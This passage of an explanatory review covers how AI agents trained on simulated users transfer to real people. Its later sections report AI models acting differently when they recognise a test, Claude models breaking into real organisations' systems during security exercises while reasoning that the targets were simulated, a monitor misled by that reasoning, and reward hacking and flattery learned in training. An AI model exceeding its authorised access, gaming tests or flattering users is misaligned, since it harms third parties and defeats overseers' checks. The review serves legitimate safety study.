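Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one AI agent and six anonymous human players. BRBot learned the best response it could find to a model that imitates human players, much as in the Overcooked study. The table shows average scores with standard errors. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%.

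| Agent | Among other AI agents | Among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 |

All three agents that used human data did much better with people than DORA did. Diplodocus clearly beat BRBot in games among AI agents, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament with people was too small to show whether Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best human players. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

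### Simulated users that pass as people

In Diplomacy, the human model chooses from a limited set of orders, but a simulated user can write anything. The same person could also reply to the same message in many ways, so training a simulator to reproduce the one recorded reply penalises it for others that would have been just as realistic.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, a different team from the one behind *CooT*, reward the simulator for being hard to tell from a person. Their method, Turing-RL, shows a judge model what a user has written before, along with the user's real next reply and a simulated one. The judge gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be the human one, to 7, if the simulated reply does. The reward is

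(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

plus a penalty for replies of unusual length. The cap at 5 removes any benefit from seeming much more human than the real person. In early experiments without it, the simulator had learned to exploit the judge.

The team then asked 360 people to pick the real reply from each pair. In chat, they picked the Turing-RL reply 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a simulator trained to match the content of the real reply and 49% for one trained only by prediction. On Reddit, the figures were 50%, 52% and 41%, in the same order. A perfect simulator would score 50%, so Turing-RL's replies in chat may fit people's idea of human writing better than real replies do. The test covered only single replies, so it could not show whether a simulated user loses patience or changes their mind over a conversation.

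Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, trained a simulator, UserLM-2.0, on whole conversations. It learned first from what WildChat users wrote, then by reinforcement learning with the reward

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the simulated user conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a small detector model classifies the messages as probably from a real user, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation after every detail has been conveyed and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too soon.

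The simulator learned to fool a fixed detector within 75 training steps, earning the maximum naturalness reward by writing longer messages over fewer turns. It exploited the detector's faults just as an agent exploits a faulty simulator. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on real conversations and on old and new simulated ones.

A conversation counted as valid if it met the quality and termination requirements, conveyed at least 80% of the details and passed as natural. The table shows percentages for 2,000 test tasks. SFTUser-14B is the learned simulator from Suh and colleagues' trial.

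| Who plays the user | Details conveyed | Passed as natural | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, role-playing | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| SFTUser-14B | 60.7 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0, before reinforcement learning | 76.0 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 96.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

UserLM-2.0 produces valid conversations more than three times as often as the best earlier simulator. But the test for naturalness is lenient, because a conversation counts as natural if any one of three detectors classifies it as real. The strictest detector learns to recognise one specific simulator. On average, it gave conversations from UserLM-2.0 a 25.3% probability of being real before reinforcement learning and 9.4% afterwards, compared with 96.4% for real conversations. Reinforcement learning kept the simulator on task but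 made its conversations easier for a specialised detector to recognise. Validity also fell from 91% for tasks with one detail to 13% for tasks with seven.

Rewarding naturalness with a poor measure can be worse than not rewarding it at all. With no naturalness reward, 42.0% of conversations passed as natural, compared with 11.3% when a fixed detector provided the reward and 14.0% or 24.5% when language models did, depending on how they scored. This seems to conflict with Turing-RL, which also relies on a language model as judge, possibly because Wang and colleagues had people and another language model assess single replies, while Gul and colleagues used trained detectors on whole conversations. Such detectors can pick up statistical patterns that a reader would miss.

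### More data and more difficult users

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OdysSim*, combined 62 public datasets into a collection of 21.4 million interactions, including chats, forum discussions and psychology experiments. They trained base models on it to avoid the habits of helpful assistants. Many of the interactions lack information about the speakers, so they had a language model write a description of each speaker's role, goal and style. They gave it only the first 60% of each conversation so that the description could not reveal the ending. A small model trained without these and other background descriptions was noticeably worse at predicting what people wrote.

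After further training on specific tasks, the resulting simulator, OSim-8B, came first or tied for first on 8 of 23 tests of human simulation, more than any frontier model in the comparison. When it played the customer in τ-bench, it scored 93.2 for reactions to errors on the User-Sim Index, almost the same as people (93.5). That score does not measure whether the reactions come at the right moments. The team also found that OSim learned to exploit language-model judges during training, and reduced this by adding programs to detect it.

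*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator on users' thoughts as well as their words, using a dataset in which people explained why they had sent each message and how they felt about the assistant's reply. The simulator learned to write a private thought before each message. The team identified 13 difficult behaviours in the data, such as judging answers by unstated criteria, gradually changing the requirements and refusing to clarify. They rewarded the simulator for showing these behaviours naturally and at suitable points in a conversation.

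On the tests from *OdysSim*, MIMESIS averaged 65.7, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 64.9, while OSim-8B averaged 58.8. MIMESIS had a much larger lead in conversation, but it had trained on tasks from the same collection.

Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent solved 82% to 84% of τ-bench tasks when frontier models played the customers and 63.6% when people did. With specially trained simulators, its success rates were all within about 10 points of the rate with people. However, the User-Sim Index study measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gap between frontier simulators and people may exist because GPT-5.5 is a stronger agent than GPT-5.2.

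The team then trained one agent with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5 in that role, and tested both agents with nine other simulated users across eight environments. The MIMESIS-trained agent did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. The average rose to 31.1 when, during training only, a coaching model turned the simulated user's thoughts and next message into advice on each of the agent's replies.

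All nine test users were language models, so it is unknown whether the gains would carry over to people.

### Is a realistic simulator a useful one?

UserLM-8B was trained on real users' messages but scores 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, while DeepSeek-V3.1, a general assistant prompted to play a customer, scores 76.0. However, in Suh and colleagues' human trial, an assistant trained with SFTUser-14B, a similarly trained simulator, did better than one trained with a role-playing model.

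Some of this conflict comes from differences in the models and tasks compared. The trial compared SFTUser-14B with a much smaller role-playing model than DeepSeek-V3.1, so it does not show that learned simulators train better assistants than the best role-playing ones. τ-bench also gives its simulated customers a detailed instruction, whereas Suh and colleagues gave their simulated users only a short summary. In Gul and colleagues' tests, the share of a task's information that the simulator conveyed was lower in tasks with seven details than in tasks with one, falling from 88% to 40% for SFTUser-14B and from 88% to 47% for UserLM-8B.

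How closely a simulator matches human behaviour is still different from how useful it is for training, which depends on how well the resulting policy does with people. A perfect simulator would be useful if the reward were also correct. An imperfect one may also be useful if its errors do not change which behaviour earns the most reward.

If a simulated user is so fussy that every conversation scores two points too low, the error has no effect on training, because the GRPO algorithm subtracts the group's average score. Making the simulated user too patient with questions does affect training, because it can cause the worse of two policies to score higher, as in the earlier customer-service example. An index that weights politeness and patience equally doesn't show which errors affect training.

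*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea precise. Two models of a person are equivalent in this paper if they lead to the same best policy for the AI, even if the modelled people behave differently. The paper's example is an app that encourages patients to do exercises for an injured shoulder. The simple model, called a chainworld, places the patient on a line that leads to recovery. At each step, the patient either exercises or skips a session, and may lose progress or give up. The app can do nothing, make exercise feel less burdensome or help the patient think about the future.

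In a chainworld, the best policy always divides the line into three zones. Far from recovery, the app does nothing because help would not work or would not be worth giving. Closer to recovery, the app helps, and closer still, the patient exercises without help. Nofshin and colleagues prove that if the best policy for a more complicated person has these three zones, some chainworld leads to the same policy. For example, the app may be unable to represent a patient who becomes less willing to exercise when it intervenes. A chainworld in which help has no effect is wrong about this patient but still leads to the right decision to leave them alone.

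The team also simulated patients who did not fit the model. With small deviations, the app that used a chainworld did better than the alternatives in 9 of 12 tests. It did clearly worse when its estimate of the distance to recovery was wrong, but a similar error about how close the patient was to giving up affected it less, so a developer with limited data should measure progress first. The study did not involve real patients, and it assumes that people do not learn and that an intervention does not become less effective with repetition.

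Training and testing may also need different simulators. A simulator used to estimate a success rate should show each behaviour as often as people do. A simulator used for training might work better if it exaggerates rare but difficult behaviour, so that the agent gets enough practice with it. To find out how much realism matters, researchers could train assistants on many simulators and check whether the more realistic ones produce assistants that people prefer. Suh and colleagues' trial had only two trained assistants, too few to answer this.

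### Policies trained on simulated players and tested on real groups

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) directly tested whether human data improved a policy. Four people play an investment game over ten rounds. Each round, they receive coins and decide how many to pay into a shared fund, which then grows by 60%. The policy is the rule for dividing the fund among them. In the unequal versions, one player receives ten coins a round and the others as few as two.

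The team trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the votes of these simulated players. New groups of people played under this rule and a rival one, then voted on which to use in a final round. The team used the results to update the player models, then repeated the cycle.

The learned rule won about 66% of votes against equal shares and 61% against returning money in proportion to contributions. It won 54.5% against a rule based on the share of their own coins that each player contributed. In the most unequal groups, players had no clear preference between these last two rules.

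In a further experiment, Koster and colleagues trained a second rule in the same way, but with simulated players who maximised their own earnings. Among 736 new participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on human-like players. When incomes were unequal, the second rule gave most of the money to the three poorer players. The richer human players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone.

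When all players received the same number of coins, people had no clear preference between the two rules. *Deep mechanism design* helps explain why. With equal coins, a rule that returns each player's contribution with interest makes it rational to contribute everything, and real players quickly learn to do so. The rational model was therefore accurate enough for groups with equal coins but not for groups with unequal coins.

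*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) is a later study of a harder problem, in which the shared fund can run out. A planner divides a fund of up to 200 units among four players, who keep some and return the rest. The returned units grow by 40%, so if the planner hands out all 200, the players have to return 143 of them, or 71%, to refill the fund.

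The team trained simulated players on several hundred human games with different allocation rules, then trained a planner to maximise the players' total earnings. They tested the planner with 40 groups of real people and compared it with three simple rules, each tested with 40 groups. The simple rules gave players equal shares, shares in proportion to what they had just returned, or a mixture of both. The table shows how many games lasted all 40 rounds with all four players still receiving something.

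| Allocation rule | Games with all four players still active |
|---|---|
| Learned planner | 55% |
| Mixture | 30% |
| Equal shares | 5% |
| Proportional shares | 0% |

Players earned about 150% more under the learned planner than under proportional shares, the simple rule that produced the highest earnings, and their earnings were more equal. The planner often cut off players who returned too little, but usually let them back in soon afterward. Proportional shares permanently excluded any player who returned nothing in one round.

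The results with people closely matched those with simulated players. This is some of the best evidence that a policy trained on simulated people can transfer. But the game is much easier to model than a conversation, because each player chooses one number per round and the training data showed how people respond to a wide range of rules. The simulation also predicted that games under the learned planner would last 271 rounds on average, which a 40-round experiment cannot test.

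### What recorded behaviour leaves out

A human model learns how people responded to the actions in its training data. If a new assistant does something that older ones never did, that data contains no direct evidence of how people will respond. WildChat records conversations with earlier assistants, so it may contain little evidence of how people react when an assistant spends an hour on a task and returns with a finished product. Gul and colleagues trained and tested UserLM-2.0 with only one assistant, and they recommend using a wider range of assistants, including poor ones. The shared-pool study partly avoided this problem by recording people's responses to many different rules.

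Preparing the data can remove important behaviour. The UserLM-2.0 team kept 199,249 of about 3.2 million conversations, partly by excluding those with only one user message. This suits a simulator of longer conversations, but it also removes everyone who left after the first answer, whether satisfied or annoyed. Even a large dataset may contain few examples of rare behaviour. Behaviour seen in one conversation in 10,000 would appear only about 20 times in the remaining data, and a model trained to predict typical messages might hardly ever reproduce it.

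Real conversations also contain private information, which a simulator may memorise and repeat. Gul and colleagues suggest privacy-aware training or artificial data that keep the style of real messages. But removing personal details could make a simulator less realistic, since users often explain what they need by describing their health, work or family.

People change their behavior in response to a new agent, and more data of the same kind cannot solve this problem. Users who find that an assistant asks good questions may start giving it less information up front. Others may stop checking its work after a month without mistakes. Nofshin and colleagues note that repeated prompts from health apps tend to lose their effect, though their own model leaves this out. The Diplomacy tournament could not test this kind of change well, because players did not know which opponent was the machine.

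## How can transfer be checked before release and corrected afterwards?

Developers cannot fully predict from data gathered in advance how people will respond to a new agent, so they also have to test the trained policy itself. The cheapest test uses simulators that were not used in training. Replaying recorded conversations costs little more, while a trial with paid participants can cost thousands of dollars. A staged release gives the most realistic evidence, but it exposes real users to any remaining faults.

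### Testing in unfamiliar simulators

A policy that exploits a flaw in one simulator will usually do worse in another that lacks the flaw, so testing it in a second simulator can reveal the problem. Zeng and colleagues used this test to discover that their customer-service agent had overspecialised to one simulated customer. The test needs no people, so a developer can repeat it after every training run.

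Testing a policy with simulators not used in its training cannot detect errors that all the simulators share. The assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with plain role-play outperformed the untrained one with new simulated users, but people showed no clear preference for it.

A simulator can also rank policies fairly well and still misrepresent how they fail. Robotics developers have begun to test policies in world models, which are neural networks that generate what a robot's camera would record after each action. The policy reacts to the generated images as if they were real. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with the settings they are meant to reproduce. The main comparison used a conventional simulator, RoboTwin, as the reference. In RoboTwin, each of five policies attempted 20 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 runs per task.

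Two experts labelled each failure by stage and by type. In a planning failure, the robot attempted the wrong thing, such as grasping the basket when it should have picked up the cloth. In an execution failure, it attempted the right thing but did it badly, such as by dropping the cloth.

The table shows how well differences between policies in each world model matched those in the reference simulator. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship. The last column gives the average error in the rates of the two types of failure. The first row compares two runs of the reference simulator, which shows how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

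| Test environment | Correlation, success rates | Correlation, failure stages | Error in failure types (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, second run | 0.94 | 0.90 | 6.1 |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 15.9 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 18.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.10 | 17.1 |
| A2World | 0.04 | −0.06 | 21.1 |
| BWM | 0.04 | 0.05 | 23.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.08 | −0.05 | 33.5 |
| DreamDojo | −0.31 | −0.12 | 22.4 |

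DW05 was the best predictor of which policies succeed, but it was almost useless for comparing where they fail. In a task where the robot arranges blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would try to improve placing, when the main problem is grasping.

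Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Only two of the seven world models predicted a decline, each of 20 percentage points, and four predicted an improvement. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, the predicted change was too small in 95% of comparisons.

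Part of that figure comes from how the team selected the pairs. They chose scenes between which success changed sharply, and a model that makes random errors will underestimate a sharp change more often than it overestimates it. Two sets of fresh runs agreed on the size of the changes to within two points on average, so chance in the reference runs does not explain the figure.

The team also tested a physical humanoid robot that swept up rubbish and collected clothes. The error in failure types averaged 9 to 24 points, depending on the world model, and the best model for one task was not the best for the other. The team tested small scene changes only in simulation.

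Simulated customers can mislead developers in the same way. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the agent alone for far fewer of the failures when the customers were people than when they were simulated.

### Replaying real conversations

In a replay test such as WildBench, the new assistant writes the next reply in a recorded conversation, so all the user's messages up to that point are real. The table compares Suh and colleagues' WildBench results with those of their human trial. Each figure is the win rate of the assistant named first. In the human trial, ties count as half a win.

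| Comparison | Replayed conversations | People |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play vs untrained | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Trained with learned simulator vs untrained | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Trained with learned simulator vs plain role-play | 63.9% | 57.3% |

The replay test identified the best assistant but overestimated its lead. In all three comparisons, the win rate was 5 to 10 points higher than in the test with people. The two tests used different tasks, and language models judged the replays, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench scores correlate closely with people's votes on Chatbot Arena (r² = 0.94). That correlation probably covers models of widely differing quality, so the benchmark may not be able to distinguish two versions of the same small model.

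A replay stops before the user reacts, so it cannot show whether a question would annoy the user or save trouble later. A different assistant also wrote the earlier replies, so the new assistant may have to deal in its fifth reply with a misunderstanding it would have cleared up in its first.

As a compromise, Suh and colleagues suggest training the assistant on real conversations that a simulated user continues for a few turns, so that the simulator's errors have less time to accumulate. But if the simulation runs for only one or two turns, the assistant may never learn habits that help only later, such as asking a clarifying question. Suh and colleagues have tried this only from the user's opening message.

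### How precise is a trial with people?

The precision of a trial depends mainly on the number of independent comparisons. If people prefer the new assistant in a share p of n independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 400, the 95% margin of error is 4.9 percentage points, so a measured win rate of 53% would be compatible with anything from 48% to 58%. Halving the margin requires four times as many comparisons, or 1,600. If the true win rate is 55%, a trial with 400 comparisons has only about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant preference. Raising that chance to 80% requires roughly 780 comparisons.

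Repeated choices by one person provide less information, because someone who likes short answers will tend to pick the shorter one every time. Suppose each person makes m choices, and let ρ be the correlation between two choices by the same person. Then n choices are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If 80 people make five choices each and ρ is 0.3, their 400 choices are worth 182, and the margin rises to 7.3 points. If everyone always repeats their first choice, ρ is 1 and the margin is 11 points.

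Suh and colleagues collected at least 450 choices from at least 90 people for each pair of assistants. They calculated the margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole conversations, which kept each person's choices together, and working out the win rate in each sample. The margins were about 4 percentage points, slightly less than the 4.6 points expected for 450 independent choices without ties, probably because ties reduce the spread of the results. The assistant trained with the learned simulator seemed to increase its lead over the conversation, but each turn had only about 90 choices, so the margin of error at each turn is roughly 10 points.

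Adding participants does not help if they behave differently from real users. Suh and colleagues tried to give participants some personal interest in the task by having them pick a topic they knew from a list and answer questions before they started, such as who would read the blog post. The program also randomised the positions of the two assistants' answers, so a habit of choosing the answer on the left could not favour either assistant.

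A trial that is precise overall may still be imprecise for particular groups. If 400 independent comparisons are spread evenly over ten groups, each group has 40, with a margin of error of 15 points. Rare failures are even harder to find. If none of 300 participants encounters a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

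### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives the new policy to a small share of users, compares them with users who still have the old one, and expands the release if nothing goes wrong. These users have their own needs and can leave at any time. The developer should randomly select who gets the new policy, because volunteers may be more patient or experienced than other users.

The larger number of conversations in a release stage makes it possible to find rarer failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a trial with 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including one, while a release stage with 30,000 has a 95% chance. But someone also has to notice the failure. If only one affected user in 20 reports it, the developer needs about 600,000 conversations for a 95% chance of receiving a report. As Ramakrishnan and colleagues found with blind spots,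 no number of acceptable outcomes proves that a situation is safe.

Some problems appear only after a release stage has ended. A two-week stage, for example, would end before users trust the assistant enough to stop checking its work, so it would miss the errors they then overlook.

The developer also has to measure the right thing. If they track only users' approval, an assistant like the one in Dragan's restaurant example will pass every stage.

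### When a model recognises a test

Tests before release are informative only if the policy behaves in them as it would in use. A language model may not, because its input often contains signs of a test and its policy can depend on them. Suppose the model treats a share q of test cases as tests. It fails at rate f₁ in those cases and at rate f₂ in cases that it treats as real. The measured failure rate is

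q · f₁ + (1 − q) · f₂

If the model treats all deployed cases as real, its failure rate in use is f₂. With q = 0.8, f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 5%, the test gives a failure rate of 1%, one fifth of the rate in use. The test can also overestimate the failure rate, if the model is more careful in situations that it treats as real. With f₁ = 30% and the same q and f₂, the test gives 25% instead of 5%.

Unrealistic simulated people make a test easier to recognise. Even a simple program could usually detect the simulated shoppers in the ConvApparel study. A language model talking to a simulated customer has at least as much information as that program, though it may not use it.

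Developers often look for signs of recognition in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This is only a partial check, because models do not always write down what influences their behaviour.

### Real systems treated as part of a test

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network, and their prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The environment was in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

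Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic found six runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had entered real systems. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed.

The July report concluded that the models had mostly taken the real systems for part of the exercise. In a fuller assessment later in 2026, Anthropic called this claim too strong, because it relied on what the models had written in their reasoning. It also reported a fourth incident, from January. The evidence differs from model to model:

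- **Claude Opus 4.7** wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript and asked whether the model was authorised to enter the system, it said yes 75% of the time.
- **Claude Mythos 5** repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.
- **An internal research model** checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy. It later recognised that a target was real and stopped, but in most reruns from that point it continued.
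- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** tried to abandon its task after accidentally making it impossible, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It then entered outside systems, which it almost always described as part of the exercise.

It is unclear whether Mythos 5 really treated its targets as simulated. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real and reran the model from there. The model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly acted as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding conversation were much more likely to interpret them as coming from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards interpretations that let it continue.

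Opus 4.7 responded more to signs about whether it had permission than to signs about whether the company was real. In reruns, it went on to interact with the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record of a business registered years earlier barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced it to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Clearly stating what the exercise included might therefore have prevented this incident, even with the internet connection open.

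Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is isolated and the task is solvable. It also asks them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may be false. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model goes beyond those limits.

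Monitors can make the same mistake as the model. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half of the actions.

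Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise to see how often its models would behave this way. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every run with such an action, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. The models might therefore do less harm to systems that they recognised as real. However, Mythos 5 had made similar claims about real systems, so this is not a reason to dismiss the results.

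The newer models improve on Mythos 5, but not on every older model. Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in only 22% of the same simulated exercises, although it had attacked a real company in the actual exercises. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because the language model that runs the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour. It also writes the messages from the people in the exercise, and the tested models may recognise these messages as artificial.

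Replaying the incident transcripts avoids much of this artificiality, but the results depend heavily on where the replay starts. Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay from a critical point in the Mythos 5 transcript, in about half of those from the Opus 4.7 transcript, and in almost none from the research model's transcript. Each replay covered only one turn, after a long series of actions by another model.

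Anthropic did all of these analyses on its own models. It has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently with access to transcripts and staff.

### Refitting the simulator

Once people use an agent, the developer can record how they respond, refit the simulated users to these records, and train the agent again. The simulator only needs to be accurate enough to rank policies correctly.

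In the earlier customer-service example, training favoured policy B, which asks ten questions, over policy A, which asks three, because simulated customers never leave. If a share x of the remaining customers leaves at each question, the policies solve these shares of all cases:

A: 0.80 · (1 − x)³

B: 0.95 · (1 − x)¹⁰

The two are equal when x is about 2.4%, and A is better above that. Suppose the company releases B, records 1,000 questions and finds that customers left after 100 of them. The estimated rate is 10%, with a margin of about 2 points if the departures are independent, which is easily enough to show that A is better. But this works only if the company keeps records of abandoned conversations.

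Refitting the simulator once may not be enough, because each new policy leads people into new situations. The learned simulator that Suh and colleagues used to train an assistant was itself trained only on conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. As an assistant changes during training, it may steer conversations into areas where this simulator responds unrealistically, and then learn to exploit the errors. They propose collecting new conversations with each updated assistant and retraining the simulator on them, perhaps with long periods of simulation in between to save money. They also propose a simulator that estimates its own uncertainty, so that training can rely less on highly uncertain responses, but they tested neither proposal.

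Koster and colleagues used this kind of cycle in their investment game, but modelling how many coins a player contributes takes far less data than modelling a conversation. A developer who refits a simulated customer should also reserve some of the new conversations for testing. Otherwise the same unusual customers could influence both the training and the test.

### Repairing training environments

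Refitting the simulated people does not fix other faults, such as tasks that have no solution or rewards that an agent can earn by cheating. Anthropic's August 2026 post describes a large-scale attempt to remove such faults. In February, the company discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to write notes to a "reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that never mentioned one. It had learned to do this in environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer.

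By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% as faulty, and used those again only after repairing them. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To study the effects such faults can have, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems to complete its task. In a later test based loosely on the OpenAI incident, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight released models ever did.

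These experiments show that flawed environments can cause dangerous behaviour, but not that they caused the incidents. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found that in about 0.025% of training episodes, the model called reckless or dishonest behaviour acceptable because the websites or applications were fake. Most of these episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, and in some, a fault made the intended solution unavailable. The websites really were fake, so the behaviour did no harm in training. A policy that learned to treat such behaviour as harmless in general would be dangerous on the real internet, but nobody has shown that this happened.

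### Training on real users' feedback

A developer can also train on ratings from real users instead of simulated ones. The transition function is then correct, at least for the people who use the product at the time, but the reward may still be wrong. Suppose 60% of users approve of a candid review of their business plan and 75% approve of a flattering one. Collecting more ratings only makes it more certain that training will favour flattery.

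The best-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI trained partly on such ratings and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI later said that its usual tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

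The trial with real users missed the problem because it relied on much the same signal as the training. People who enjoy flattery will reward it in training and approve of it in a trial. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns like those of its expert testers, even when user trials look good.
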